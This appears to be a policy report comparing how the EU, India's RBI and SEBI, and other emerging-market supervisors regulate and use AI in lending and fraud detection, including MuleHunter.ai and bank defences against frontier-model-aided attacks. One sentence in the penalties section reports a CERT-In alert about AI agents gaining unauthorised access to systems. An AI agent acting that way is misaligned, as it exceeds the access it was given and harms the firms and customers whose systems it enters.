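Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus was largely cosmetic and mainly bought time. This is mostly fair for banks, whose main duties in credit scoring have been delayed but not changed. Smaller firms gained a little more, such as simplified documentation.

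The EU's record on legal certainty is mixed so far, although a statute should make duties clearer than guidance does. Firms spent the first half of 2026 preparing for an August deadline that the EU dropped a week beforehand. They also still don't know for certain how the Act treats simple models. The ECB wanted the EU to exclude standalone linear and logistic regressions, which predict default from a weighted sum of a few factors, because anyone trained in statistics can see how they work. The Omnibus did not adopt this exclusion.

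The ECB is right that such models are easy to explain, but a regression that relies on postcode can still be unfair. A better compromise would exempt simple models from some of the technical documentation but keep the borrower's right to an explanation, which would cost the lender little. The RBI avoids the argument over definitions by covering every model, even pricing spreadsheets. But because it only says what lenders "should" do, lenders are less sure what they can get away with, and borrowers have nothing to enforce.

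The RBI can revise its guidance whenever it learns that a test doesn't work. The EU took almost eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to adoption in July 2026, to pass the Omnibus, which mainly changed some dates. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a full new law, but the basic duties are fixed. This rigidity would be a serious drawback for AI agents because they are so hard to validate. It matters much less for the right to an explanation, because borrowers will need to know why they were refused a loan whatever technology the lender uses.

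The RBI could give borrowers that right without an AI Act by adding a similar duty to its binding lending Directions, as it already has with consent and complaints. In the EU, the right came first from data protection law and the courts. The vendor's duties would be harder to copy because the RBI has no general power over software companies. Making a vendor warn all forty lenders about a faulty update would probably take legislation, or a standard contract clause that every lender had to use.

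## How India's regulators promote AI and check its use

The RBI encourages banks to use AI, inspects those that do, and supplies banks with an AI tool built by one of its subsidiaries. The tool looks for bank accounts that criminals use to move stolen money, and 26 banks were running it by March 2026. The RBI has reported much less progress on the other support its FREE-AI committee proposed, and it does not say in its published account of its supervisory work how many of its staff can examine AI.

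### The governor's case for AI

RBI governor Malhotra told banks at the FIBAC conference in August 2026 not "to sit on the sidelines" of AI. He argued that AI could assess borrowers with little credit history from their cash flows, tax filings and utility payments, and that voice services in Indian languages could bring in people whom banking apps now exclude. He said AI could also cut costs, help staff serve more customers and catch frauds that fixed rules miss. He said this was not a mandate, but he urged every bank to ask how it could adopt AI faster.

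Malhotra also listed seven risks, including bias, herding and the loss of human judgement. He asked banks to treat some safeguards as immediate priorities, such as a complete inventory of the AI they use, including AI in products they had bought. Most of these safeguards resemble those in the model risk guidance the RBI issued four months later.

Malhotra went further than the RBI's rules on one point. He said that if AI advises a lender to turn down a small firm's loan application, the firm and the RBI are both "entitled to know why". The RBI's lending Directions don't give the tailor in Nagpur that right. Malhotra asked banks only to build the capacity to explain such decisions, which they could do without ever sending rejected applicants an explanation.

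A month later, in *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance*, Malhotra (2026) told fintechs that too much of the industry's effort went to customers who already had bank accounts and credit records. He also warned firms against building a business around the gaps between regulatory categories. A vendor that calls its scoring service a software licence to avoid inspection would be an example.

### Which of the committee's proposals exist

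The RBI said in its *Annual Report* (2026), published in May, that it was still assessing the FREE-AI committee's recommendations, including those the committee had marked as short-term.

| Proposal | What the RBI had reported by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI sandbox | Planned: the RBI intended to "initiate steps" towards one by March 2027 |
| Shared data and computing | No launch |
| Fund for home-grown AI models | No launch |
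| Standing committee on AI | No appointment |
| AI policy framework for the whole sector | In progress |

The RBI has run a general regulatory sandbox since 2019. By March 2026, it had received 134 applications and chosen 37 for testing, of which 21 had completed their tests successfully. That sandbox suits firms with a working product to try on customers. The AI sandbox would help at an earlier stage by letting firms test algorithms with shared computing power and selected data, according to Computer Weekly. The NBFC in the loan example could use the AI sandbox to compare the vendor's model with a simple scorecard.

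A small co-operative bank would gain less from cheap shared computing, because it has nobody to build or test a model. A tested, ready-to-use model would probably help it more. NIPFP, a research institute under the finance ministry, criticised the committee for not tailoring its recommendations to each kind of firm.

Reuters' *India cenbank committee recommends AI framework for finance sector* (2025) described the fund as a way to encourage models suited to Indian finance. A fund needs a budget, so some delay is understandable. The lack of a standing committee is harder to explain, since a committee would cost very little and could have advised on everything else. The RBI may have done some of this work without announcing it.

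The RBI has made more progress with shared non-AI systems that can supply AI with data. Its Unified Lending Interface lets lenders fetch records such as land titles from many sources over one connection. By March 2026, the interface had 117 lenders and 134 data services. A farmer in Vidarbha with no credit history may benefit more from a lender receiving their land record in seconds than from a better algorithm.

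### The people and systems that check AI

The RBI promotes AI and checks its use through separate departments, although they all answer to the same governor. The FinTech Department runs the sandbox and promotes new tools, the Department of Supervision inspects firms, and the Enforcement Department handles penalties.

In the year to March 2026, the RBI's Department of Supervision studied how the firms it supervises were adopting AI. It also sent all major banks questionnaires to map how they and their technology suppliers depend on one another, including questions about AI applications. For the following year, it planned to review the cyber risks that firms' own AI tools create. The RBI's annual report does not include the adoption study's findings, so it is unclear whether inspectors tested any models or only asked about them.

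Supervision of small lenders is less developed. The RBI planned to start using a structured framework for supervising base-layer NBFCs only in 2026-27, and was still working out how to focus on the riskiest urban co-operative banks. Inspectors using a framework for the first time are unlikely to start by examining a lender's scoring model.

The RBI's use of AI in supervision, known as suptech, is also at an early stage. The RBI planned a proof of concept that would sort complaints about selected commercial banks by root cause. If a bank's model began to give lower scores to people who earn in cash, such a tool might reveal a cluster of complaints from shopkeepers before an inspector found the problem. It would miss the NBFC in the loan example, which is not a commercial bank, and customers who never complain. The RBI also plans an AI platform for its whole organisation, according to FinTech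 BizNews' *e-Kuber 3.0 To Be Integrated With Common Bank-wide Enterprise Platform* (2026).

In April 2026, RBI deputy governor Swaminathan J said that supervision could not rely on periodic reports and backward-looking assessments, Informist reported. The RBI has said little about training its supervisors to use AI to supervise in other ways. In its annual report, it listed AI among the topics its supervisors had discussed with Russia's central bank and said it planned new manuals for its senior supervisory managers.

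SEBI has long had an Integrated Market Surveillance System, which combines trading data from the exchanges with depositories' records of who holds shares, and alerts staff to unusual patterns. If someone who has never traded a company's shares buys ₹30 lakh worth two days before a takeover, the system can flag the trade, but an investigator still has to prove that the buyer knew about the takeover. The share of alerts that lead to a proven case is therefore a better measure of how well such a tool works than the number of alerts.

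SEBI also learns about some of the AI that firms use from the quarterly reports it has required since 2019. IRDAI has less information because it is still waiting for a system that records why insurers reject claims.

### How far an inspector's time would go

An RBI inspector could review roughly 10 models a year, assuming that a proper review of one model takes 15 working days and that the inspector can spend 150 days a year on reviews.

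The first two rows below use the RBI's 2025 survey of 612 firms, which counted AI applications in use or under development. The other two use assumed counts of 20 models of any kind at each of those firms and three at each of 6,000 smaller lenders.

| What the RBI reviews once a year | Models | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI used in credit underwriting | 80 | 8 |
| All AI applications in the survey | 583 | 58 |
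| All models at the 612 firms | 12,240 | 1,224 |
| The same, plus the smaller lenders | 30,240 | 3,024 |

The RBI can't review every model its guidance covers, so it has to rely on each lender's own validation and check a sample. But eight inspectors would be enough to review the surveyed firms' AI applications that help decide who gets a loan, and 24 would be enough even if the number of those applications has tripled since 2025.

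Reviewing shared models once would save even more time. If forty NBFCs use one vendor's scoring service, reviewing it in full at each one would take 600 days. Reviewing the model in full once, then spending two days at each NBFC to check how it uses the scores, would take 95 days. To plan these reviews, the RBI would need the sector-wide list of models that its June draft left out.

### How MuleHunter.ai finds suspect accounts

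The RBI's best-known AI tool is MuleHunter.ai, built by its subsidiary, the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH). The name refers to mule accounts, which are bank accounts that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. The account's owner may be a criminal or, for example, a student who rented it out for ₹5,000.

Banks used to look for mule accounts mainly with fixed rules. A rule might flag any account that receives more than ₹1 lakh and sends it out the same day. That would catch the student's account, but also the account of a caterer who takes an advance for a wedding and pays suppliers that afternoon. A criminal who learned the limit could avoid being flagged by moving ₹95,000 at a time. RBIH found that such rules produced many false alarms, worked slowly and still missed many mule accounts.

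MuleHunter instead weighs many features of an account's behaviour and transactions, using patterns from real frauds. Each account's score is the estimated probability that it is a mule. For example, the student's account might score 93% because eight strangers paid into it within an hour, and the caterer's 15% because the suppliers are the same every month. Each bank decides which scores to investigate and what to do next, and the tool itself does not block anything.

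By the end of March 2026, 26 banks had installed MuleHunter and four more were installing it. In April, the finance ministry's top official for financial services urged banks to adopt it, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026). *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the RBI discussed wider use with the heads of large banks in July.

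There is little public evidence on results. In 2025 an RBI official said that Canara Bank had achieved 95% accuracy in detecting mule accounts, according to Moneycontrol. For a bank with one million accounts, of which 5,000 are mules, that could mean that the system caught 4,750 of the mules or that it classified 950,000 of all the accounts correctly.

| Possible meaning of "95% accuracy" | Result |
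|---|---|
| The tool classifies 95% of all accounts correctly | Worse than flagging nothing, which would be right 99.5% of the time |
| It catches 95% of mules and clears 95% of honest accounts | It flags 4,750 mules and 49,750 honest accounts |
| 95% of the accounts it flags are mules | 50 of every 1,000 flagged accounts are honest |

The third would be an excellent result. With the second, only about one in eleven flagged accounts would be a mule, far too few to justify freezing accounts on a flag alone.

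Malhotra said in November 2025 that MuleHunter had a "good success rate", according to Rediff's *RBI Governor*. EaseMoney, citing the Free Press Journal, reported that the tool detected 20,000 accounts a month, but did not say how many of those were mules. The government's cybercrime centre identified 27.37 lakh (2.74 million) mule accounts and prevented ₹9,518 crore of fraud, according to ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026). Nobody has shown how much of that was due to MuleHunter.

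### When a flag is wrong

Mistakes will matter more as banks share their suspicions and act on them faster. The RBI's next system, the Digital Payment Intelligence Platform, starts with a registry of suspected accounts that banks can consult before they open a new one. The RBI said seven banks were in the pilot in March 2026. In a second phase, AI will score the risk of payments as people make them. Saha (2026) reported in *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* that a bank could let a low-risk payment through at once, delay a medium-risk one and investigate a high-risk one.

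In September the RBI proposed letting banks immediately hold amounts they link to fraud and giving the customer 20 days to explain, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). Suppose a tailor sells a wedding outfit for ₹12,000 and the buyer pays with stolen money. The bank holds the ₹12,000, which is more than half the tailor's monthly earnings. An order book and a photograph of the outfit might settle the matter if someone at the bank looks at them promptly. Holding only the suspect amount is much fairer than freezing the whole account, which would leave the tailor unable to pay the rent.

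On 27 November the RBI issued final rules for payments banks, with a uniform, time-bound procedure for restricting highly suspicious accounts from July 2027, according to Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026). A deadline helps honest customers, and a duty to correct the registry would also help them. If one bank clears a customer but the registry still lists the account, the next bank will suspect the customer too.

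### Who validates the regulators' own models

The RBI's model risk guidance applies to the firms the RBI regulates, not to the RBI itself. But MuleHunter is a third-party model for a bank, so under the guidance each of the 26 banks should have it validated independently, even if RBIH has already tested it.

A bank that doubts a vendor's fraud detector can complain, demand documents or buy another. It will be less willing to tell the RBI that the RBI's own tool flags too many honest customers, especially after the governor has praised it. An inspector may also be slow to criticise a bank for relying on the tool too much.

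The banks that use MuleHunter have the evidence they need to test it. Each could fully investigate 500 flagged accounts and report how many were mule accounts. It could do the same with 500 accounts that scored just below its cut-off, to see what the tool misses. If the banks pooled their results, an outside body such as a university could publish error rates without revealing how the tool works. In its annual report, the RBI gave the number of banks that use MuleHunter but no error rate.

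The same problem will arise with the RBI's complaint-sorting tool and with any AI that SEBI uses to pick trades for investigation. A supervisor's model can direct inspectors to the wrong firms for years without anyone outside the regulator knowing. The RBI could reasonably hold its own models to the standard it sets for banks, by keeping an inventory of them and giving each one an owner and a validator who did not build it.

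### The response to attacks aided by frontier models

In 2026 the regulators reacted fastest to the risk that attackers would use frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A model that finds familiar weaknesses faster gives a bank less time to fix them. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) wrote in an IMF note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, that entirely new kinds of attack were not the core concern. In its May advisory, SEBI also warned of threats to confidential data and of one firm's weakness spreading through a connected market, according to Finsec Law Advisors.

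The RBI sent an advisory to commercial banks on 27 April and a similar one to non-bank payment operators on 1 June, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026). The RBI told them to patch critical systems faster, run drills for AI-aided attacks and prepare staff for deepfake calls. All About Fintech reported that firms had until 30 June to submit a board-approved plan to close gaps in their defences. The newsletter described the requirement as applying to every regulated entity, but KPMG's list of recipients does not include non-banking financial companies (NBFCs).

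Half of the advisory concerns the banks' own AI, and on some points it is more specific than the model risk guidance. Under the advisory, banks should treat an AI agent with access to their systems as a privileged user, with narrow permissions, approval for certain actions and a complete log. For example, an agent that renegotiates due dates could open only the accounts it is handling. Banks should also log the inputs, outputs and decisions of their important AI systems. The RBI wanted these logs for investigating attacks, but an auditor could also use them to reconstruct why a bank's model refused someone a loan.

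According to Outlook Business, a survey of banks and NBFCs in the RBI's June stability report found that AI-enabled attacks ranked as the most important near-term cyber challenge, and that staff training and the ability to preserve digital evidence needed improvement.

A bank that wants to find its weaknesses before an attacker does may have to give a foreign company's AI model access to its code. Outlook Business reported that Anthropic had made Mythos available in more than 15 countries, including India, by June, but that firms were asking whether using such systems would expose their internal designs. A bank can reduce the risk by testing a copy of its system with no customer data in it, though the code itself may still be sensitive.

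In August, Malhotra wanted banks to use their contracts with every AI vendor to secure a right to audit, a right to explanation and a credible exit plan. He did not set separate terms for foreign vendors. An Indian co-operative bank has little chance of auditing an American AI company. An exit plan is more realistic, but the bank needs to test it. If its chatbot has run on one company's model for two years, a replacement may fail to follow half of the instructions written for the original. The bank could check whether the plan works by running the replacement each quarter on the chatbot's questions from the previous month.

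### Penalties and public incidents

The RBI imposed 241 penalties totalling ₹26.33 crore (₹263 million) in the year to March 2026. Its published figures group them by type of firm and don't show whether any involved AI.

That does not show that AI caused no breaches. If a bank's model overcharged borrowers, the RBI would cite its interest rate rules, and the word "AI" might never appear in the order. The RBI had also not yet issued its model risk guidance, which is not binding. Co-operative banks received 172 of the penalties (71%), and urban co-operative banks were among the firms least likely to use AI in the 2025 survey.

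In *RBI Flags AI-Enabled Cyberattacks as Top Threat to Indian Banking Sector* (2026), the OECD's incident monitor classed the RBI's June warning as a hazard because the article it assessed reported no attack that had caused harm. SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha* site, however, lists a 5 November alert from CERT-In, the government's cyber emergency team, about an "escalation of AI-driven attacks" on financial firms by a group it calls Crafty Falcon. The site also lists an October alert about AI agents that had gained unauthorised access to systems. The listing does not identify victims or losses.

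Regulators are likely to hear about attacks because firms have to report cyber incidents. SEBI adopted an international format for those reports in August 2026, and the RBI plans to do the same, which should make it easier to spot the same attacker hitting a bank and a broker. Regulators may not hear about a model that makes bad decisions. When the vendor's faulty April update led the NBFC to refuse 1,200 good applicants, there was no breach or outage, so the NBFC had no cyber incident to report. The RBI also left the committee's proposal for reporting AI failures out of its June draft. The RBI could therefore have no AI incidents on record while many lenders were making the same mistake.

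## How other emerging-market supervisors balance adoption and oversight

Supervisors in other emerging markets also encourage AI that they have limited means to check. Indonesia's supervisor has written a long AI guide for banks. Most of the others apply their general rules while they find out what firms are doing. They save effort by relying on boards, auditors, sandboxes or software for part of the checking.

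### What supervisors know and can do

The first four rows below come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which surveyed 130 financial authorities, 51 in advanced economies and 79 in emerging ones. The last row comes from a separate survey cited in CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*.

| Share of authorities | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
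|---|---|---|
| Use AI at scale in their own work | 33% | 10% |
| Are running pilots | 43% | 27% |
| Are exploring AI or barely use it | 24% | 63% |
| Expect AI to transform how they meet their objectives by 2030 | 17% | 36% |
| Have at least one suptech tool, with or without AI | 85% | 53% |

Expectations of AI are highest among the authorities that use it least. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggested that emerging-market authorities may hope AI will let them skip expensive older systems and make up for a shortage of supervisors. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), these authorities have also first adopted suptech in areas such as licensing and financial inclusion. Faster licensing lets more firms into the market without making their models easier to inspect.

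In its summary, CGAP, a research group housed at the World Bank, mistakenly describes the 85% and 53% as the shares that use AI-powered tools, but the figures cover suptech of every kind. About 30% of 120 emerging-market authorities were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier.

Supervisors' adoption of AI looks much faster if using a single tool is enough to count. Among 35 supervisors that gave data to the trade publication Central Banking, the share using AI rose from 24% to about 74% in a year (*Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, 2026). Their most common use was summarising documents. S&P Global's *Closing the gap* reports that only 2% of supervisory authorities have deployed generative AI widely, compared with 30% of financial institutions. Summarising tools save supervisors time, but supervisors still need staff who can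 judge whether a vendor's model treats cash earners fairly.

*Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank survey of 27 emerging-market authorities, including 17 from Africa and the RBI. Only three of the 27 used AI for core supervisory work, none of them in Africa. Nearly half said they lacked the systems, resources and processes to monitor how firms were using AI. Twelve of the African authorities listed skills gaps among their five biggest obstacles to using AI themselves, and nine cited a lack of in-house expertise to assess vendors' AI tools. An authority without that expertise will also struggle to assess a scoring model that a lender has bought.

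Supervisors worldwide have little data on AI. Of about 120 authorities that responded to a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 24% collected data on AI adoption, 18% on dependence on outside providers and 5% on discrimination or exclusion. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board called these monitoring efforts "early stage" and found model governance and third-party dependence especially hard to track. The board listed indirect indicators that authorities could use alongside direct ones. For example, a jump in a lender's cloud spending might show that it has adopted AI, but not whether the AI works.

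### Surveying firms first

Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia (BNM), has gathered evidence before writing rules. According to The Sun's *Financial service providers increasingly adopting AI*, 71% of banks and development finance institutions had at least one AI application in 2024, up from 56% in 2023, and the share of insurers rose from 58% to 77%. Because BNM has figures for two years, it can measure growth, which the RBI could not do from its 2025 survey alone.

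Bank Negara Malaysia (BNM) published a discussion paper in August 2025 on its regulatory approach to AI and the areas where it wanted the industry to work together, according to The Star's *Bank Negara advances key initiatives to boost digitalisation* (2025). The paper is not binding. In it, BNM considers how existing rules may need to change and asks firms for their views, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. South Africa's financial authorities and the Central Bank of Kenya also surveyed firms in 2025.

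Sending a questionnaire to every bank can take only a few weeks of staff time, and it keeps a supervisor from writing rules for uses that hardly exist. But firms can report only what they measure. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of 263 firms did not monitor their models for bias, so a question about bias would mostly produce blanks or guesses. A supervisor would learn more by asking each lender how many people applied, were approved and defaulted, with separate counts for cash earners and salaried people. Lenders can count these without AI expertise.

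Surveys also go out of date quickly. AI use among Malaysian banks rose by 15 percentage points in a year, so a supervisor that takes two years to write rules based on a survey may be regulating a market that has changed considerably.

### Extending existing rules

Most of the authorities that Boeddu and colleagues studied were not writing AI-specific rules to protect consumers, partly because their general consumer protection rules already applied to AI. Relying on existing rules saves a lot of drafting, and it can work well when the rule concerns what happens to the customer.

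Under South Africa's National Credit Act of 2005, a person refused credit can ask the lender for the dominant reason in writing. Applicants in India have no such right. The South African rule applies whether a loan officer or a machine learning model made the decision, so a lender that uses a model needs to be able to find out what lowered the applicant's score. The regulator would still have to reject replies that give only a low score as the reason.

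Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, including decisions about their credit. They can also ask for the criteria behind a decision, subject to trade secret protection. But the law does not require a human to do the review, so a lender could run an application through the same model again and get the same score.

Announcing that general rules also cover AI will change very little if nobody inspects lenders' credit decisions. Boeddu and colleagues note that conduct supervision, which covers how firms treat customers, is often new in emerging markets, and that authorities varied widely in how closely they examined AI in credit assessment. One African authority knew that firms were using AI heavily in underwriting and that customers had complained, but had not decided what to do. CGAP adds that most emerging-market authorities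 have adopted risk-based supervision, which concentrates on the biggest risks, but few have fully put it into practice.

### Relying on boards and foreign standards

Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) went much further than BNM in telling banks what to do. In April 2025, it published *Tata Kelola Kecerdasan Artifisial Perbankan Indonesia*, a guide to AI governance for banks that it described as a "minimum reference".

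The guide relies heavily on the people who run each bank. Every board member should have a basic understanding of AI, and at least one should have adequate knowledge of its use in banking. An AI committee should include at least the directors in charge of IT and risk management, along with the heads of IT, risk, compliance, legal and the units that use AI. The guide lists fourteen tasks for the committee, ranging from escalating high-risk uses to monitoring how systems perform. A bank can give this work to its existing IT steering committee instead of setting up a new one.

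If the arrangement works, OJK can question one committee at each bank instead of examining every model. But the committee's review could become a formality. Its members might approve a credit model after a vendor's forty-minute presentation, and the minutes would still show that the right people attended. An inspector would learn more by asking for the last model the committee rejected or sent back, since a committee that has approved thirty models and questioned none is probably not checking much.

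Small banks will struggle to find a director who knows AI. OJK (2025) acknowledged when it launched the guide that technology was very expensive, and it urged banks to keep considering mergers. Fewer, larger banks would be easier to supervise and could demand more from vendors. But a faulty model at a merged bank would affect more borrowers, who would have fewer other banks to try.

OJK also saved effort by drawing on the EU's AI Act, guidance from the Basel Committee of banking supervisors, and practice in the United States, China, Singapore and Japan. Its guide compares foreign rules over more than sixty pages. The chapter on supervision and audit uses methods from professional bodies for auditors, and the risk classes follow the EU's, according to PwC's *Digital Trust NewsFlash* (2025).

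Many supervisors also borrow from existing frameworks. In the Cambridge survey, 42% of authorities used the EU AI Act as a reference and 41% used guidance from international financial bodies, while only 5% used the African Union's AI strategy. Borrowing can save years of work, and international vendors already know the terms.

A rule borrowed from another jurisdiction can be much weaker without the laws that support it there. In the EU, a vendor of a high-risk scoring model will have its own duties, backed by fines. A guide for Indonesian banks can classify the same model as high-risk, but the bank still has to secure the vendor's cooperation by contract. The original rule may also change. OJK published its guide fifteen months before the Digital Omnibus amended the EU's AI Act, so a bank that closely follows the parts drawn from EU rules needs to check which version it is following.

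The guide is addressed mainly to banks, so its clearest expectations apply to firms that already have compliance departments. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* expects it to become a reference point for fintechs as well.

### Sandboxes and supervisors' own tools

Fifteen of the 27 authorities in the World Bank survey used regulatory sandboxes to engage with firms on AI. In a sandbox, the firm produces much of the evidence, and the supervisor learns about a product before millions of people use it. But the test covers only one version of a model, used by volunteers or a limited group of customers, and the results may no longer apply if the vendor changes the model afterwards. A supervisor could require firms to report approvals, defaults and complaints for a year after the test ends.

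Brazil's central bank has instead built tools that examine firms' data. It supervises close to 1,900 institutions, too many to inspect closely every year. Since 2018 it has created about 40 trial AI projects, ten of which have led to tools in regular use, Boeddu and colleagues report. One tool, ADAM, can analyse up to three million loans and flag those for which a lender may have set aside too little for expected losses, and supervisors then review the results. Another extracts information from auditors' reports. The central bank finds such tools especially valuable for lower-risk institutions that might otherwise get little attention.

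ADAM could help catch a bad credit model without anyone inspecting the model. If a Brazilian lender underestimated defaults, as the NBFC did in Tiruppur, its estimate of expected losses would be too low. But a loan portfolio contains only people who got loans, so it would not include the 1,200 good applicants refused after the vendor's faulty April update. A supervisor would need data on applications as well as loans to find them.

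Brazil's record also suggests that building tools is expensive, since about three in four of its trial projects did not lead to a tool in regular use. A small central bank that can afford only two or three projects might end up with nothing, so sharing would help. Sixteen central banks in southern Africa have issued common guidelines for their own use of AI, and sharing a tool that already worked would probably save them more. But if all sixteen used the same tool, they would miss the same problems, so at least one should check a sample of firms by hand each year.

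South Africa's prudential and conduct authorities began with their own staff's use of generative AI. Staff were already keen to use it, and the authorities decided it would be difficult to stop them, so they offered training and began providing approved tools with limits on sharing sensitive data. They are also developing chatbots that answer questions using internal records and legislation. The chatbots should speed up supervisors' work, but they don't test lenders' AI models.

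| Country | What it asks of firms | What it had left open in 2025 | What it can check with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | AI committee, directors who understand AI, risk classes | Fintechs, which are not the guide's main audience | Banks' own committees and audits |
| Malaysia | Compliance with existing rules; views on the discussion paper | AI-specific requirements | Yearly figures on adoption |
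| South Africa | Compliance with existing rules, including reasons for refusing credit | AI-specific requirements | A sector survey; general AI tools for staff |
| Brazil | Compliance with existing rules, including reviews of automated decisions | AI-specific requirements | Ten AI tools that grew out of trials, including one that analyses loan portfolios |

Brazil has the strongest means of checking in this group, and Indonesia has the most detailed expectations. A supervisor with a small budget would probably benefit most from South Africa's rule that lenders must give refused borrowers a reason on request, because each borrower who asks does a small part of the checking.

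### Lighter rules and digital credit

The RBI's FREE-AI committee proposed lighter compliance for small loans because it thought heavy requirements could deter lenders. Lenders in Africa and Latin America have made small loans by phone for years, often scoring borrowers from phone and payment records, and their experience provides some evidence for testing that view.

The most encouraging evidence is from Kenya. M-Shwari, launched in 2012, offers small loans over mobile phones, usually for a month. Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, compared people whose credit scores were just above and just below the level needed for a loan. About a third of those who qualified borrowed. For people near the cut-off, access to the loans made households 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without some expense after a setback such as an illness. But a licensed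 bank made the loans, so the study is evidence for letting supervised lenders try new kinds of credit score, not for leaving lenders unsupervised.

For years, Kenya let app-based lenders without a banking licence operate outside the central bank's supervision. They reached many borrowers but drew widespread complaints about high charges, misuse of personal data, and shaming borrowers by contacting their friends and relatives. Parliament gave the central bank power over these lenders in 2021, and licensing rules followed in March 2022. It is hard to know how much of the lenders' earlier growth was due to the lack of rules, because mobile money and cheap smartphones were spreading at the same time.

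*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in Nigeria in which a digital lender approved some applicants at random, whatever their credit score. After about three months, those approved reported greater well-being. The experiment ruled out large short-term effects on income, spending and the ability to cope with shocks, whether the benefits promoters hoped for or the harms critics feared. A loan for a sewing machine might raise income more than a small cash loan, but it would also leave the borrower with a larger debt if the business failed.

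*Too Fast, Too Furious?*, a study of a digital lender in Mexico by Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, found that doubling loan delivery time from ten hours to twenty cut the likelihood of default by 21%. If 20 borrowers in 100 would have defaulted with the faster loan, about 16 would with the slower one. The other four would keep a better credit record and find it easier to borrow again. In this case, a somewhat heavier rule could leave more people with access to credit a year later, although a lender might see any delay as a barrier to inclusion because speed is one of digital credit's main attractions. A fixed waiting period for every loan would be too crude, since it would hurt borrowers with urgent needs, such as someone who needs medicine that night.

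These studies support making small loans easy to get from supervised lenders. They provide much weaker support for reducing checks on the scoring models, because none of them measured what happens when a supervisor relaxes validation. A supervisor could test this by choosing 20 of 40 small lenders at random and letting them use simplified validation for a year, while all 40 reported approvals, defaults and complaints for first-time borrowers. If the 20 approved more of these borrowers than the other lenders did, with no more defaults or complaints, that would justify keeping the simplified rule.
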